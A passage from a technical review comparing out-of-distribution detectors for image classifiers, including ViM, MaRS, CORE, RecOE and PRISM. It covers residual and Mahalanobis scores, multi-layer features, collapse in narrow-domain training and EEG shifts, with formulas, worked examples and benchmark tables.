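How ViM compares with distance scores depends on the networks tested, as Müller and Hein's disagreement with Janiak and colleagues over Mahalanobis++ showed. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested 17 scores on five networks, and ViM came fifth with an average AUROC of 81.6%. Their own method came first, and a Mahalanobis distance on features of unit length came second with 83.6%. ViM came second on a Swin transformer with 89.6%, but on a ViT it reached only 77.4%, less than the 79.3% of the energy score alone.

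Adding the logits can also make a good residual score worse. On the medical images that Di Salvo and colleagues used, ViM had an average AUROC of 57.4%, while the PCA residual alone had 85.0%. The backbone was a general-purpose ViT with no medical training, and they trained a single linear layer on its features to produce the logits. Confidence in the top class, used as a score, was barely better than chance at 55.8%, so the logits contributed mostly noise.

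### Weighting the directions of the residual

The other way to improve on the plain residual is to change how the detector scores it. MaRS, the method of Di Salvo and colleagues, replaces the squared length of an autoencoder's residual with

$$r^\top\Sigma_r^{-1}r,$$

where $\Sigma_r$ is the covariance of the residuals of familiar images. For a PCA reconstruction, the same idea gives

$$\sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}=M^2-T^2,$$

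the part of the full Mahalanobis distance that Moghaddam and Pentland had simplified with a single weight $\rho$. MaRS restores a separate weight for each direction, along with the difficulty of estimating the small ones.

Unequal weights matter only if the residual varies much more in some directions than in others. Di Salvo and colleagues measured this on one pair of collections, with tissue images as the familiar inputs and breast cell samples as the novel ones, and found over 90% of the residual variance in fewer than a third of the directions. The ratio of novel to familiar images' squared deviations was on average 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the others, but the plain squared length gives those low-variance directions almost no influence.

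The table shows the AUROC for their five tests.

| Familiar and novel images | PCA residual | Autoencoder residual | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, other scanners | 92.1% | 86.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Tissue, other tumours and species | 82.9% | 77.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Tissue, unrelated cell images | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adult chest X-rays, children's | 92.9% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
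| Skin lesions, lesions of another type | 57.3% | 50.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |

MaRS improves on the plain autoencoder residual in every row, but its lead over Mahalanobis++ is small, 86.0% to 85.3% on average. Di Salvo and colleagues report that this lead is statistically significant over three runs of the five tests. But Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run, so the 15 comparisons are not independent, and the lead would not be significant if only the five averages were compared. The practical advantage of MaRS is that it needs no class labels. It also held up better on a backbone with twice as many features.

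MaRS should use features taken before the backbone's final normalisation layer. That layer evens out the variances across directions, which helped the other detectors but removed the differences that MaRS uses.

### The direction of the residual in each class

CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses the direction of a residual and ignores its length. The reconstruction is unusually crude. It keeps only the part of the feature vector along $w$, the weight vector of the predicted class, so the residual covers all the other directions:

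$$r=z-\frac{z^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Yang and colleagues average the residuals of each class's training images and scale the result to length 1. The score for a new image is the cosine of the angle between its residual and this average. CORE uses the training images to standardise the cosine and the energy score, then adds them.

Suppose that $w=(1,0,0)$ and that residuals in this class typically point along $(0,1,0)$. The feature vectors $(5,2,0.5)$ and $(5,-0.5,2)$ have the same logit for the class and the same residual length, 2.06. The cosines between their residuals and the typical direction are 0.97 and −0.24, so the second vector is unusual only in the direction of its residual.

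Complete neural collapse would leave no variation within a class for such a test to use. CORE relies on features that do not fully collapse to the class mean and that differ from it in a way typical of the class. The effect was weak in three convolutional networks, where the average cosine was 0.05 to 0.09 higher for familiar images than for novel ones. The gap was 0.27 in a ViT and 0.33 in a Swin transformer.

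Averaged over the five networks, the AUROC was 81.3% for the cosine alone, 80.6% for the energy score alone, and 84.9% for the two combined, the best result of the 17 scores. An average direction is much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. The ImageNet results used about 13 training images per class, and using all the training images raised the AUROC by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between the residual and energy scores, which is low enough for combining them to help. They attribute the combination's success to the two signals failing almost independently, because the residual is perpendicular to $w$. This overstates the independence, since perpendicular parts of a vector can still vary together from input to input. The energy score also includes the logits of all the other classes, which depend on the residual.

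CORE had mixed results on novel images that resemble the training data. On the Swin transformer, it raised the AUROC on NINCO from 84.4% for the energy score to 90.9%. On a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, it lowered the AUROC from 79.2% to 77.4%, because the residuals of such similar objects point in similar directions.

### A second subspace for known outliers

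All the methods so far fit the subspace to familiar images only. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a second subspace fitted to a collection of known outliers, images that they expect to resemble future novel inputs. After scaling the features to length 1, their method, RecOE, computes the novelty score

$$N(z)=Q_{\text{fam}}(z)-Q_{\text{out}}(z),$$

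the squared residual from the familiar subspace minus the squared residual from the outlier subspace. An input is novel if the outlier subspace reconstructs it better.

RecOE adjusts the network and both subspaces in a short period of further training. One part of the loss trains each subspace to reconstruct its own images, and another penalises it for reconstructing the other subspace's images too well. This penalty is meant to stop once the squared residual reaches a set margin. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set the margin to 5, so the penalty never stops. The feature vectors have length 1, which limits their squared distance from their mean, and therefore the squared residual, to 4.

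With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and outliers drawn from ImageNet-21k, RecOE had an average FPR95 of 36.3%, compared with 49.5% for Mahalanobis++ on the original network. RecOE did much better on iNaturalist (7.9% against 50.2%) but much worse on Textures (55.1% against 5.7%), probably because the outliers resemble species and scenes far more than close-ups of surfaces.

Most of the gain came from retraining the network. With the network frozen and only the subspaces learned, FPR95 was 46.8%. Retraining without the outlier subspace gave 38.2%, so that subspace accounts for less than two points. Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 20% to 53% of the images in five test collections drawn from ImageNet-21k, and some of the training outliers are probably familiar too. Shen and colleagues also note that good detection is not guaranteed for novel inputs unlike the known outliers.

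### When the residual alone fails

The residual can become useless if the chosen dimension is too small or too large. For the plate with variances of 9, 4 and 0.01, setting $k=1$ makes the ordinary variation along the second axis part of the residual, and the squared residual of a familiar input averages 4.01. Point B, half a unit above the plate, has a squared residual of 0.25, which is lower than that of about 80% of familiar inputs. With $k=3$, every input has a residual of zero, so only $k=2$ detects B.

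Ndiour and colleagues chose $k$ to keep a fixed share of the variance, and in 2020 they tuned that share on a separate collection of novel images. Wang and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to the number of classes, in line with neural collapse, or to between a third and two thirds of the number of features when there are fewer features than classes. They used 1,000 directions for BiT and 512 for the ViT, and found that the AUROC changed little over a wide range of $k$.

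Zöngür and colleagues rank directions by their influence on the logits rather than by variance, using a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix. They choose $k$ so that the influential and uninfluential parts of the training features have nearly the same average length. Like setting $k$ to the number of classes, this rule needs no novel images.

No choice of $k$ helps much if familiar features fill the whole space, as they do in the middle layer of the CIFAR-10 network. This is most likely in networks with more classes than features. A ViT with 768 features cannot fit 1,000 equally spaced class means, and even with complete collapse the means could occupy every direction. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the residual alone outperformed the energy score on BiT (84.1% to 78.5%) but not on the ViT (92.9% to 94.9%).

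The residual can also be smaller for novel inputs than for familiar ones. On the ResNet-50 that Shen and colleagues used, a standard PCA residual had an AUROC of 87.8% on Textures, but 52.0% on iNaturalist and about 45% on two collections of scenes. When a scene from either collection was compared with an ImageNet photograph, the scene therefore had the shorter residual about 55% of the time. Mahalanobis++ reached 84.1% and 78.9% on the same two collections, so the features did contain information that could separate the scenes from ImageNet.

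No residual can detect novel inputs that lie inside the subspace, and near-novel inputs seem especially likely to lie there. Zöngür and colleagues found that the directions with little influence on the logits help mainly with far-novel images, while near-novel images are easier to detect in the influential directions. In 2020, Ndiour and colleagues tested both the residual and a likelihood computed inside the subspace. They called the two scores complementary by design and planned to combine them, but their 2022 method uses only the residual.

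## PRISM, a single score that multiplies the two tests

Krumpl and colleagues' detector, PRISM (Projected Representation with Intermediate-layer Subspace Modeling), multiplies the squared residual by the distance to the nearest class inside the principal subspace. It takes its features from several layers at once, whereas ViM works at the penultimate layer.

### Why the choice of layer matters

The early layers of an image network respond mostly to edges, colours and simple shapes, while the late layers respond mostly to features that separate the classes. Images from a new scanner may therefore look unusual in an early layer but almost normal in the penultimate one.

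In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) measured the distance after every operation of a ResNet-18 trained on chest X-rays. They pasted grey squares or white rings onto held-out scans. The squares were easier to detect in the earlier layers, and the AUROC for the rings peaked at a different depth. Layer weights tuned for one shape made the other harder to detect.

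Real changes showed the same pattern. For a network trained on scans without any support devices, detecting scans with pacemakers had an AUROC of 57.1% at the last hidden layer and 75.1% at the best layer. For a network trained on men's scans and tested on women's, the AUROC was 55.6% at the last hidden layer and 72.2% at the best layer, which was slightly earlier in the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas picked the best layers from the test results, so 75.1% and 72.2% are upper bounds. The last hidden layer was a poor choice in both cases, and including it also made combinations worse. On the pacemaker scans, an equally weighted sum over layers reached 64.5% with that layer and 71.4% without it.

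They suggest running several detectors at different depths, each with its own limit. This reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% (the average of the accuracies on familiar and novel scans), compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. The detectors' limits were tuned on both kinds of novel scan, which a hospital would not have in advance.

Krumpl and colleagues tested how far layer weights depend on the images used to tune them by fitting weights for the four stages of a ResNet on one novel collection at a time. The weights favoured the early stages for some collections of tissue images, the middle stages for surgical videos, and the late stages for ImageNet. Even SSB-Hard and NINCO, which are both near-novel to ImageNet, led to different weights. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) similarly finds that the best combinations of layers are fairly stable for one training dataset but differ greatly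 between datasets.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detectors on medical images, and Lee and colleagues' weighted sum of distances came first. Its average AUROC on near-novel images was 96.1%, compared with 80.7% for ViM in second place. However, its weights were again tuned on novel images, and much of its success seems to come from detecting changes of scanner. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but did far worse when only the cell type differed. Krumpl and colleagues tested the same method on ImageNet, where its AUROC was 54.4%, close to chance, while the plain distance at the penultimate layer reached 89.8%.

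### From an image to a score

PRISM avoids layer weights by joining the features before it measures anything. It takes outputs at regular intervals through the network, which for a ResNet means the outputs of its four stages. It averages each channel over the image, as Lee and colleagues did, scales each layer's vector to length 1, as in Mahalanobis++, and joins the results end to end:

$$z=\left[\frac{z^{(1)}}{\lVert z^{(1)}\rVert},\;\dots,\;\frac{z^{(L)}}{\lVert z^{(L)}\rVert}\right].$$

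The stages of a ResNet-50 have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so the joined vector has 3,840 features.

Without the scaling, a layer with large values could fill the principal subspace by itself, because PCA chooses directions by variance. When Krumpl and colleagues left the scaling out, the average AUROC fell from 93.5% to 87.9%.

The next step is a PCA of the joined training vectors, of which PRISM keeps the first 512 directions. If $W$ holds these directions and $\mu$ is the overall mean, the coordinates inside the subspace are $u=W^\top(z-\mu)$. PRISM fits class means $m_c$ and a shared covariance $S$ to these coordinates. The two tests are then

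$$T^2=\min_c\,(u-m_c)^\top S^{-1}(u-m_c),\qquad Q=\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2,$$

and the novelty score is

$$N(z)=T^2\times Q .$$

Krumpl and colleagues negate the score so that familiar inputs score higher. Everything needed to compute it comes from familiar images, and the settings are the same for every dataset. With ResNet-50 and batches of at least 16 images, the calculation added less than 1% to the running time.

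To keep $S$ invertible, Krumpl and colleagues regularise it with a constant of 0.001. With four layers, the joined vector has a squared length of 4, so the total variance is below 4 and the 512 kept directions average less than 0.008 each. If they add the constant to each variance, it more than doubles any variance below 0.001. The kept directions with the least variance then count for much less than they would in an exact Mahalanobis distance, which gives some protection against badly estimated eigenvalues.

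### The product on points A, B and C

Multiplying the two terms removes the need to put them on a common scale. If every residual were ten times as large, every score would be too, and the ranking would stay the same. A sum needs constants to balance its terms, such as the two control limits in Yue and Qin's combined index.

But a product is zero whenever either factor is zero. On the plate, A lies far out in the plane, B lies above the centre and C is ordinary. The sum below adds the two tests after dividing each by its 1% limit, which is 9.21 for the distance and 0.066 for the residual.

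| Point | In-subspace distance | Squared residual | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.8 |
| C | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The product ranks A and B as more familiar than C, and as more familiar than any input that deviates even slightly in both respects. For Gaussian features with the plate's variances, a familiar input's product exceeds $p$ with probability $e^{-10\sqrt p}$. C therefore scores higher than 51% of familiar inputs, A and B score higher than none, and the AUROC over the three points is 17%, compared with 81% for the sum.

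The product does better when an input is moderately unusual on both measures. Its 1% limit on the plate is 0.21. The point (8.4, 0, 0.24), which neither separate test flagged, has a distance of 7.84 and a squared residual of 0.058. Their product is 0.45, more than twice the limit.

The problem is smaller with real features because neither factor comes close to zero. With 512 Gaussian directions, the in-subspace distance of a familiar input averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, about 6% of the mean. A ResNet-18 has 960 joined features, which leaves 448 directions for the residual. If these had equal variances, the squared residual would vary by about 7% around its mean, and the product of the two factors by about 9%.

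Now take a novel input like A, with a distance 40% above average and an ordinary residual. Its product is 1.4 times the familiar average, more than four standard deviations too high. For small deviations the product and the sum give nearly the same ranking, because

$$(1+a)(1+b)=1+a+b+ab,$$

and the last term is tiny when $a$ and $b$ are small.

The two rules still disagree when one test rises and the other falls. An input with twice the usual distance and half the usual residual has an ordinary product. If each test is divided by its average on familiar inputs, the same input has a sum of 2.5 instead of the usual 2, which is clearly abnormal. Shen and colleagues' results on scenes show that the residual can fall for novel inputs, though a fall by half would be extreme.

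Krumpl and colleagues compared adding the scores after normalising them with multiplying them. Adding gave an average AUROC of 93.24% and an FPR95 of 24.2%, and multiplying gave 93.47% and 23.7%. This small gap is weak evidence that multiplying is better. Their other reason for multiplying, that it needs no extra statistics to put the scores on one scale, seems stronger.

### Photographs, medical images and factory images

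Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors on ten tasks. Three use photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Three come from the medical benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, where the networks classify cells in tissue slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The other four cover almonds, wheat, kernels and food-grade products, and come from *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a collection of 3.1 million pictures in 444 classes from a prototype industrial sorting machine.

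The table gives the AUROC for PRISM and seven of the others. "Weighted layers" is Lee and colleagues' method, the only one here that uses novel images for tuning. GRAM compares correlations between channels at many layers.

| Detector | Photographs | Medical | Factory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.36% | 94.86% | 96.56% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.16% | 84.09% | 96.12% | 89.13% |
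| Weighted layers | 74.82% | 98.41% | 93.81% | 89.01% |
| ViM | 85.19% | 81.02% | 94.54% | 86.92% |
| GRAM | 87.46% | 75.12% | 97.55% | 86.71% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.77% | 83.51% | 95.31% | 86.53% |
| Residual | 74.24% | 85.40% | 86.24% | 81.96% |
| Confidence in top class | 81.49% | 57.82% | 73.06% | 70.79% |

PRISM leads on photographs and comes second on the other two. About three quarters of its 4.8-point lead over Mahalanobis++ comes from the medical images. On ImageNet, the two methods are nearly level, at 89.96% and 89.88%.

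Logit-based scores do badly on the medical images, where networks can be more confident about novel inputs than familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the instrument classifier gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on familiar frames but 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs.

The averages also depend on how Krumpl and colleagues grouped the novel images, because each average gives equal weight to near-novel inputs, far-novel inputs and what they call extreme inputs, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier or holiday snaps shown to an almond sorter. PRISM is very good at detecting extreme inputs, with an AUROC of 100% on every extreme test for the factory tasks. On near-novel photographs, its AUROC averages 79.8% over the three photograph tasks, below plain confidence in the top class (80.3%), Mahalanobis++ (81.1%) and the relative Mahalanobis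 distance (83.6%). On near-novel medical images, however, PRISM averages 87.2% and Mahalanobis++ 73.1%.

PRISM isn't the best choice for every factory task either. On food-grade products it scored 90.1%, and 15 of the 22 other detectors scored higher, including the network's confidence in its top class.

Krumpl and colleagues also ranked all the detectors on 140 combinations of task, network and novel collection. PRISM had an average rank of 3.0, well ahead of GRAM and Mahalanobis++ at 6.3, a gap they report as statistically significant. The significance test treats the 140 results as independent, but many of them reuse the same novel images, so the significance is probably overstated. PRISM's consistency across networks is more persuasive. On factory images, GRAM fell from 97.6% with a ResNet-18 to 88.8% with a small transformer, while PRISM fell only from 96.6% to 94.7%.

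### What each test contributes

Krumpl and colleagues ran PRISM with one term at a time to see whether it needs both tests. The table gives the AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. The ImageNet and factory image results are averages over three networks, and the table leaves out CIFAR, which is why PRISM's overall figure is 93.47% here and 93.92% above.

| Images | Distance alone | Residual alone | Product |
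|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.94% (38.6%) | 76.39% (58.2%) | 89.88% (35.8%) |
| Medical | 91.42% (32.3%) | 95.72% (17.2%) | 94.86% (21.1%) |
| Factory | 95.21% (16.1%) | 93.82% (20.3%) | 95.67% (14.0%) |
| Average | 92.19% (29.0%) | 88.64% (31.9%) | 93.47% (23.7%) |

The product has the best average AUROC and FPR95, but it beats both single tests on both measures only on the factory images. On ImageNet, adding the residual to the distance barely changes AUROC but lowers FPR95 by almost three points. On medical images, the product does worse than the residual alone on both measures.

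Choosing the better test for each kind of image in advance, the distance for ImageNet and factory images and the residual for medical ones, would give an average AUROC of 93.62% and an average FPR95 of 24.0%, about the same as the product. Multiplying therefore helps mostly by avoiding the risk of picking the wrong test. That is useful because nobody knows what novel inputs will arrive, but it supports a weaker claim than Krumpl and colleagues' conclusion that robust detection requires both tests. The averages also don't show how many individual images only one of the tests would catch, whereas Ayad's count for moulding faults did show this.

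The residual's weakness on ImageNet may come from the number of classes. PRISM's 512 directions may be too few for 1,000 class means, which would leave some of the variation between familiar classes in the residual. The medical tasks have about a dozen classes at most, so their means fit easily.

Results for other subspace sizes are consistent with this, though the changes are small. Increasing the number of directions from 512 to 768 raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 89.88% to 89.97% and lowered it on medical images from 94.86% to 93.47%. For a network with 960 joined features, 768 directions leave only 192 for the residual. With 256 directions the overall average was 93.50%, slightly higher than with 512, so PRISM does not need a carefully tuned $k$.

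### How much comes from joining the layers

Most of PRISM's advantage over Mahalanobis++ comes from the joined features. The next table uses the same averages as the ablation.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer | 88.37% | 39.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ at each layer, equal weights | 90.12% | 32.1% |
| In-subspace distance on the joined vector | 92.19% | 29.0% |
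| Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector | 92.81% | 24.8% |
| PRISM | 93.47% | 23.7% |

A single Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector already gains 4.4 of the 5.1 points. Splitting the distance in two and multiplying the parts adds the remaining 0.7. Even the residual alone, computed on the joined features, scores 88.64%, slightly better than Mahalanobis++ at the penultimate layer.

Joining the layers' features also works better than adding up separate distances, because a joint covariance includes the correlations between layers. For example, two layers might have one feature each, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95, the same numbers as for the pump and its flow sensor. A novel input with features of +1 and −1 looks normal at each layer, where its squared distance is 1, and the sum of 2 is exactly the average for familiar inputs. But the combination is unusual,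 so the joint squared distance is 2/0.05 = 40, far above the 1% limit of 9.21.

*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without a residual. It joins the penultimate layer to an earlier one, chosen where the features become sharply more compressed, and computes one Mahalanobis distance. On a ViT with ImageNet as the familiar data, its average AUROC was 92.2%, compared with 89.8% for Mahalanobis++. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the layers of a transformer with calculated weights before measuring the distance. It reached 94.3% on the same test, but according to Hossain and colleagues it also fine-tunes the classifier. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances from several blocks, which worked better than the last layer alone in deeper networks.

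A longer vector needs a larger covariance matrix, which can cancel the benefit of joining layers. Hossain and colleagues showed this on a training set with very unequal class sizes, using blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs as the novel inputs. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 74.9%. Joining a second layer raised it to only 76.1%, and shrinking the covariance with Ledoit and Wolf's formula then raised it to 84.4%. PRISM addresses the same problem by estimating variances in only 512 directions and leaving the rest to the residual.

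### Novel images that PRISM accepts

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, PRISM had an FPR95 of 82.7% on the SSB-Hard images, compared with 70.8% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Some of these images are hardly novel. Among PRISM's most confident mistakes, Krumpl and colleagues found a hot-air balloon assigned to ImageNet's balloon class and a cruise liner assigned to its ocean liner class. One photograph labelled "black olives" showed a pizza, which is an ImageNet class. In NINCO, where the labels are cleaner, PRISM matched a child drinking a glass of milk to the ice lolly class, probably because the child fills most of the picture.

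PRISM also failed in cases that overlapping labels don't explain. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, it accepted 89% of the novel images. Its AUROC was 70.6%, well below the 78.5% achieved by using confidence in the top class. In the surgical videos, it accepted 75% of the near-novel frames. Frames with no clear instrument tended to fall into the "no instrument" class, which is broad enough to include almost anything. The almond sorter had similar trouble with white objects because blanched almonds are the only mostly white class it knows.

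## Narrow-domain models whose novel inputs pass both tests

The almond sorter accepts white objects partly because it has only had to tell one kind of product from another. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on a single domain causes such mistakes. A domain is a shared visual style or subject, such as tissue slides from one type of microscope or satellite images from one sensor. Features of the shared style don't help separate the classes, so training doesn't favor keeping them. An image from another domain can then produce ordinary features and pass both tests.

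### How training discards features

A linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose that each training image consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is +1 for one type of tissue and −1 for the other. The second, $x_2$, measures colour and varies slightly around zero in both. The model computes features $z=Ax$, classifies them with weights $w$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top Ax}\right)\right]+\frac{c}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert^2\right),$$

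where $y=\pm1$ is the tissue type and the second term penalises large weights. Any weight on colour increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best $A$ ignores colour. A street photograph with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=50$ therefore gets exactly the same features as the first tissue type. Its distance from the class mean and its residual are both zero, and no other score computed from these features could detect it.

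Deep networks don't necessarily discard the unused features so completely, but several effects move them in that direction. Neural collapse removes variation within classes, and training with random colour changes makes the network ignore style. Classes with very varied images collapse less, because the network cannot remove the variation without losing features it needs.

Yang and colleagues measure the collapse by the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that the features use:

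$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

The effective rank equals the number of features if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. For the plate it is 1.9. In ResNet-50 networks with 2,048 features, trained on eight narrow datasets, the effective rank was within 15% of the number of training classes on six of the datasets. For colon tissue, with six classes, it was 5.2, and variation within classes made up 0.9% of the total variance.

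### The theorem

The theorem concerns a nearest-neighbour score $S$, the Euclidean distance from a feature vector to one of its nearest training vectors (the tenth nearest, say). It splits each feature vector into its projection onto the principal subspace and a residual $r$, and it has four conditions:

- Familiar inputs have short residuals, with $\mathbb{E}\lVert r\rVert^2\le\tau^2$.
- Familiar and novel features differ mainly along directions in which familiar features hardly vary. Each of these directions has $\lambda_i/\lambda_1\le\rho$, with $\rho$ far below 1.
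- Inside the principal subspace, novel features nearly coincide with familiar ones, with an average gap of at most $\varepsilon$.
- Novel inputs also have short residuals. The theorem's statement omits this condition, but the proof uses it.

The conclusion is

$$W_1\left(S_{\text{fam}},S_{\text{nov}}\right)\le L\varepsilon+4L\tau^2,\qquad L\le1.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. For sets of equal size, it is the average gap between scores after sorting both sets and pairing them in order. The constant $L$ limits how fast the score can change as the feature vector moves. A move changes the vector's distance to a neighbour by no more than the length of the move, so $L$ is at most 1. If the two groups nearly coincide inside the subspace and neither extends far outside it, their scores must be similar.

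The term $4\tau^2$ is too small, however, because it comes from a bound on squared distances and the score is not squared. Suppose training vectors fill a plane so densely that familiar inputs score almost zero, and novel inputs lie 0.1 above the plane. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the theorem limits the difference in scores to 0.04, but the actual difference is 0.1. Replacing $4\tau^2$ with $2\tau$ corrects the bound.

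Detection is possible even under the corrected bound. In this example, every novel input scores higher than every familiar one, so the AUROC is 100%. A small gap between novel and familiar scores impairs detection only if the familiar scores vary by more than the gap.

The Mahalanobis distance needs a separate argument because it magnifies deviations along directions of low variance. Yang and colleagues consider a version with shrinkage, which adds a constant $\gamma$ to every variance. The residual $r$ then contributes at most $\lVert r\rVert^2/\gamma$ to the squared distance. For a squared residual of 0.0004, this limit is 0.04 if $\gamma$ is 0.01, but 40 if $\gamma$ is 0.00001. The residual therefore has little effect on the distance only if $\gamma$ is large compared with the squared residual. Without shrinkage, the argument gives no limit.

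A similar result covers confidence and energy scores. It assumes that the last layer's weights barely respond to directions outside the principal subspace.

### Training with a broader teacher

To restore the missing features, Yang and colleagues use a second network, DINOv2, as a teacher. DINOv2 was trained on a wide range of images, and its weights stay fixed. For each training image, they take the teacher's feature vector $u$, subtract the overall mean, and remove the part that lies in the span of the class means. The remainder, $u_{\text{dom}}$, describes how images vary apart from their class.

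The classifier learns to predict the direction of this vector from its own features $z$ while it learns the classes:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(h(z),u_{\text{dom}}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and $h$ is a small extra network. To reduce the second term, the classifier has to keep features it would otherwise discard. The method needs no novel images, and it adds no computation at inference because the teacher and $h$ are used only during training.

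To test the result, the researchers held out about a third of each dataset's classes as near-novel images, and used digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays as far-novel ones. They reverse the usual definition of FPR95, using it for the share of familiar images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the novel ones. The table gives this false-alarm rate for the Mahalanobis distance with ordinary and teacher-guided training; guessing would give a rate of 95%.

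| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank, ordinary | Other domains, ordinary | Other domains, guided | Held-out classes, ordinary | Held-out classes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.7% | 0.7% | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 3.7% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 13.7% | 1.8% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 6.3% | 2.7% | 75.5% | 64.4% |
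| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.2% | 35.2% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 30.2% | 31.7% | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 46.5% | 33.9% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Average | | | 22.5% | 15.6% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Guided training helped with inputs from other domains on six of the eight datasets, and with held-out classes on six. The paper's summary reports larger average improvements, from 25.6% to 13.9% and from 70.1% to 59.1%, which don't match the individual dataset results. Classification accuracy mostly held steady or improved, but fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses.

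The results support the collapse theory only in part. On kidney tissue, where the features had collapsed severely, the false-alarm rate on images from other domains was 79.2% for the energy score, 31.5% for the nearest-neighbour score and only 3.7% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the low-variance directions still held a strong signal. In 38 of 40 training runs, novel inputs from the eight datasets also had longer residuals on average than familiar ones, a difference that a residual test could use.

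The severity of the collapse also did not predict which datasets would fail. The features for rocks collapsed least, yet their false-alarm rate on other domains was the second highest, possibly because there were only 1,245 rock photographs from which to estimate variances for 2,048 features. Guided training raised the effective rank for yoga poses from 4.5 to 47.0 without improving detection of other domains.

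Held-out classes were much harder to detect. ViM did no better on them than the Mahalanobis distance in the summary figures, and both scored 70.1% under ordinary training. Images of a new tissue type share their style with the training images, so restoring style features does little to separate them.

### A loss that tightens the classes

If collapse hides novel inputs, a loss that tightens the classes should make detection worse. In Ray's experiment on CIFAR-10, adding such a loss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and the average AUROC fell. The experiment used features from an early and a late stage of a ResNet-18, joined and scaled to unit length.

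With the loss, AUROC was lower on every kind of novel image. It was 91.6% against 93.7% without the loss on house numbers, 89.6% against 90.8% on unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and 99.8% against 100% on noise. Ray repeated the training only for the version with the loss. None of its five runs matched the average AUROC of the single run without the loss, which suggests that the loss lowers AUROC but doesn't establish it.

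The experiment also doesn't isolate the Mahalanobis distance. Ray trained a small network on house numbers and noise to combine the distance with two other scores, so the loss may have affected detection in other ways.

Yang and colleagues tried supervised contrastive training, which also pulls each class together. For images from other domains, it raised the Mahalanobis distance's false-alarm rate on five datasets and lowered it on three, so tighter classes don't always worsen detection. The rate rose from 30.2% to 75.1% on yoga poses but fell from 12.7% to 4.1% on colon tissue.

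### Brain recordings that move closer to the class means

A shift can also make novel inputs look more familiar than the familiar ones. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found this in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained one classifier to separate normal from abnormal recordings in the TUAB dataset and another to diagnose dementia in the CAUEEG dataset. They then created novel inputs by altering the test recordings to imitate equipment and processing errors. The table gives the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC for some of these alterations.

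| Alteration | TUAB | CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| All channels shuffled | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Activity below 8 Hz filtered out | 28.5% | 15.3% |

The results in the last row are far worse than guessing. Even the mildest version of this filter, which removed activity below 2 Hz, gave AUROCs of 34.8% and 26.3%.

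Bomatter and Gouk don't give a cause. One possibility is that slow activity includes strong signals from eye blinks and body movement, which vary greatly between short segments. Without these signals, segments would be more alike, and their features would cluster more tightly around the class means.

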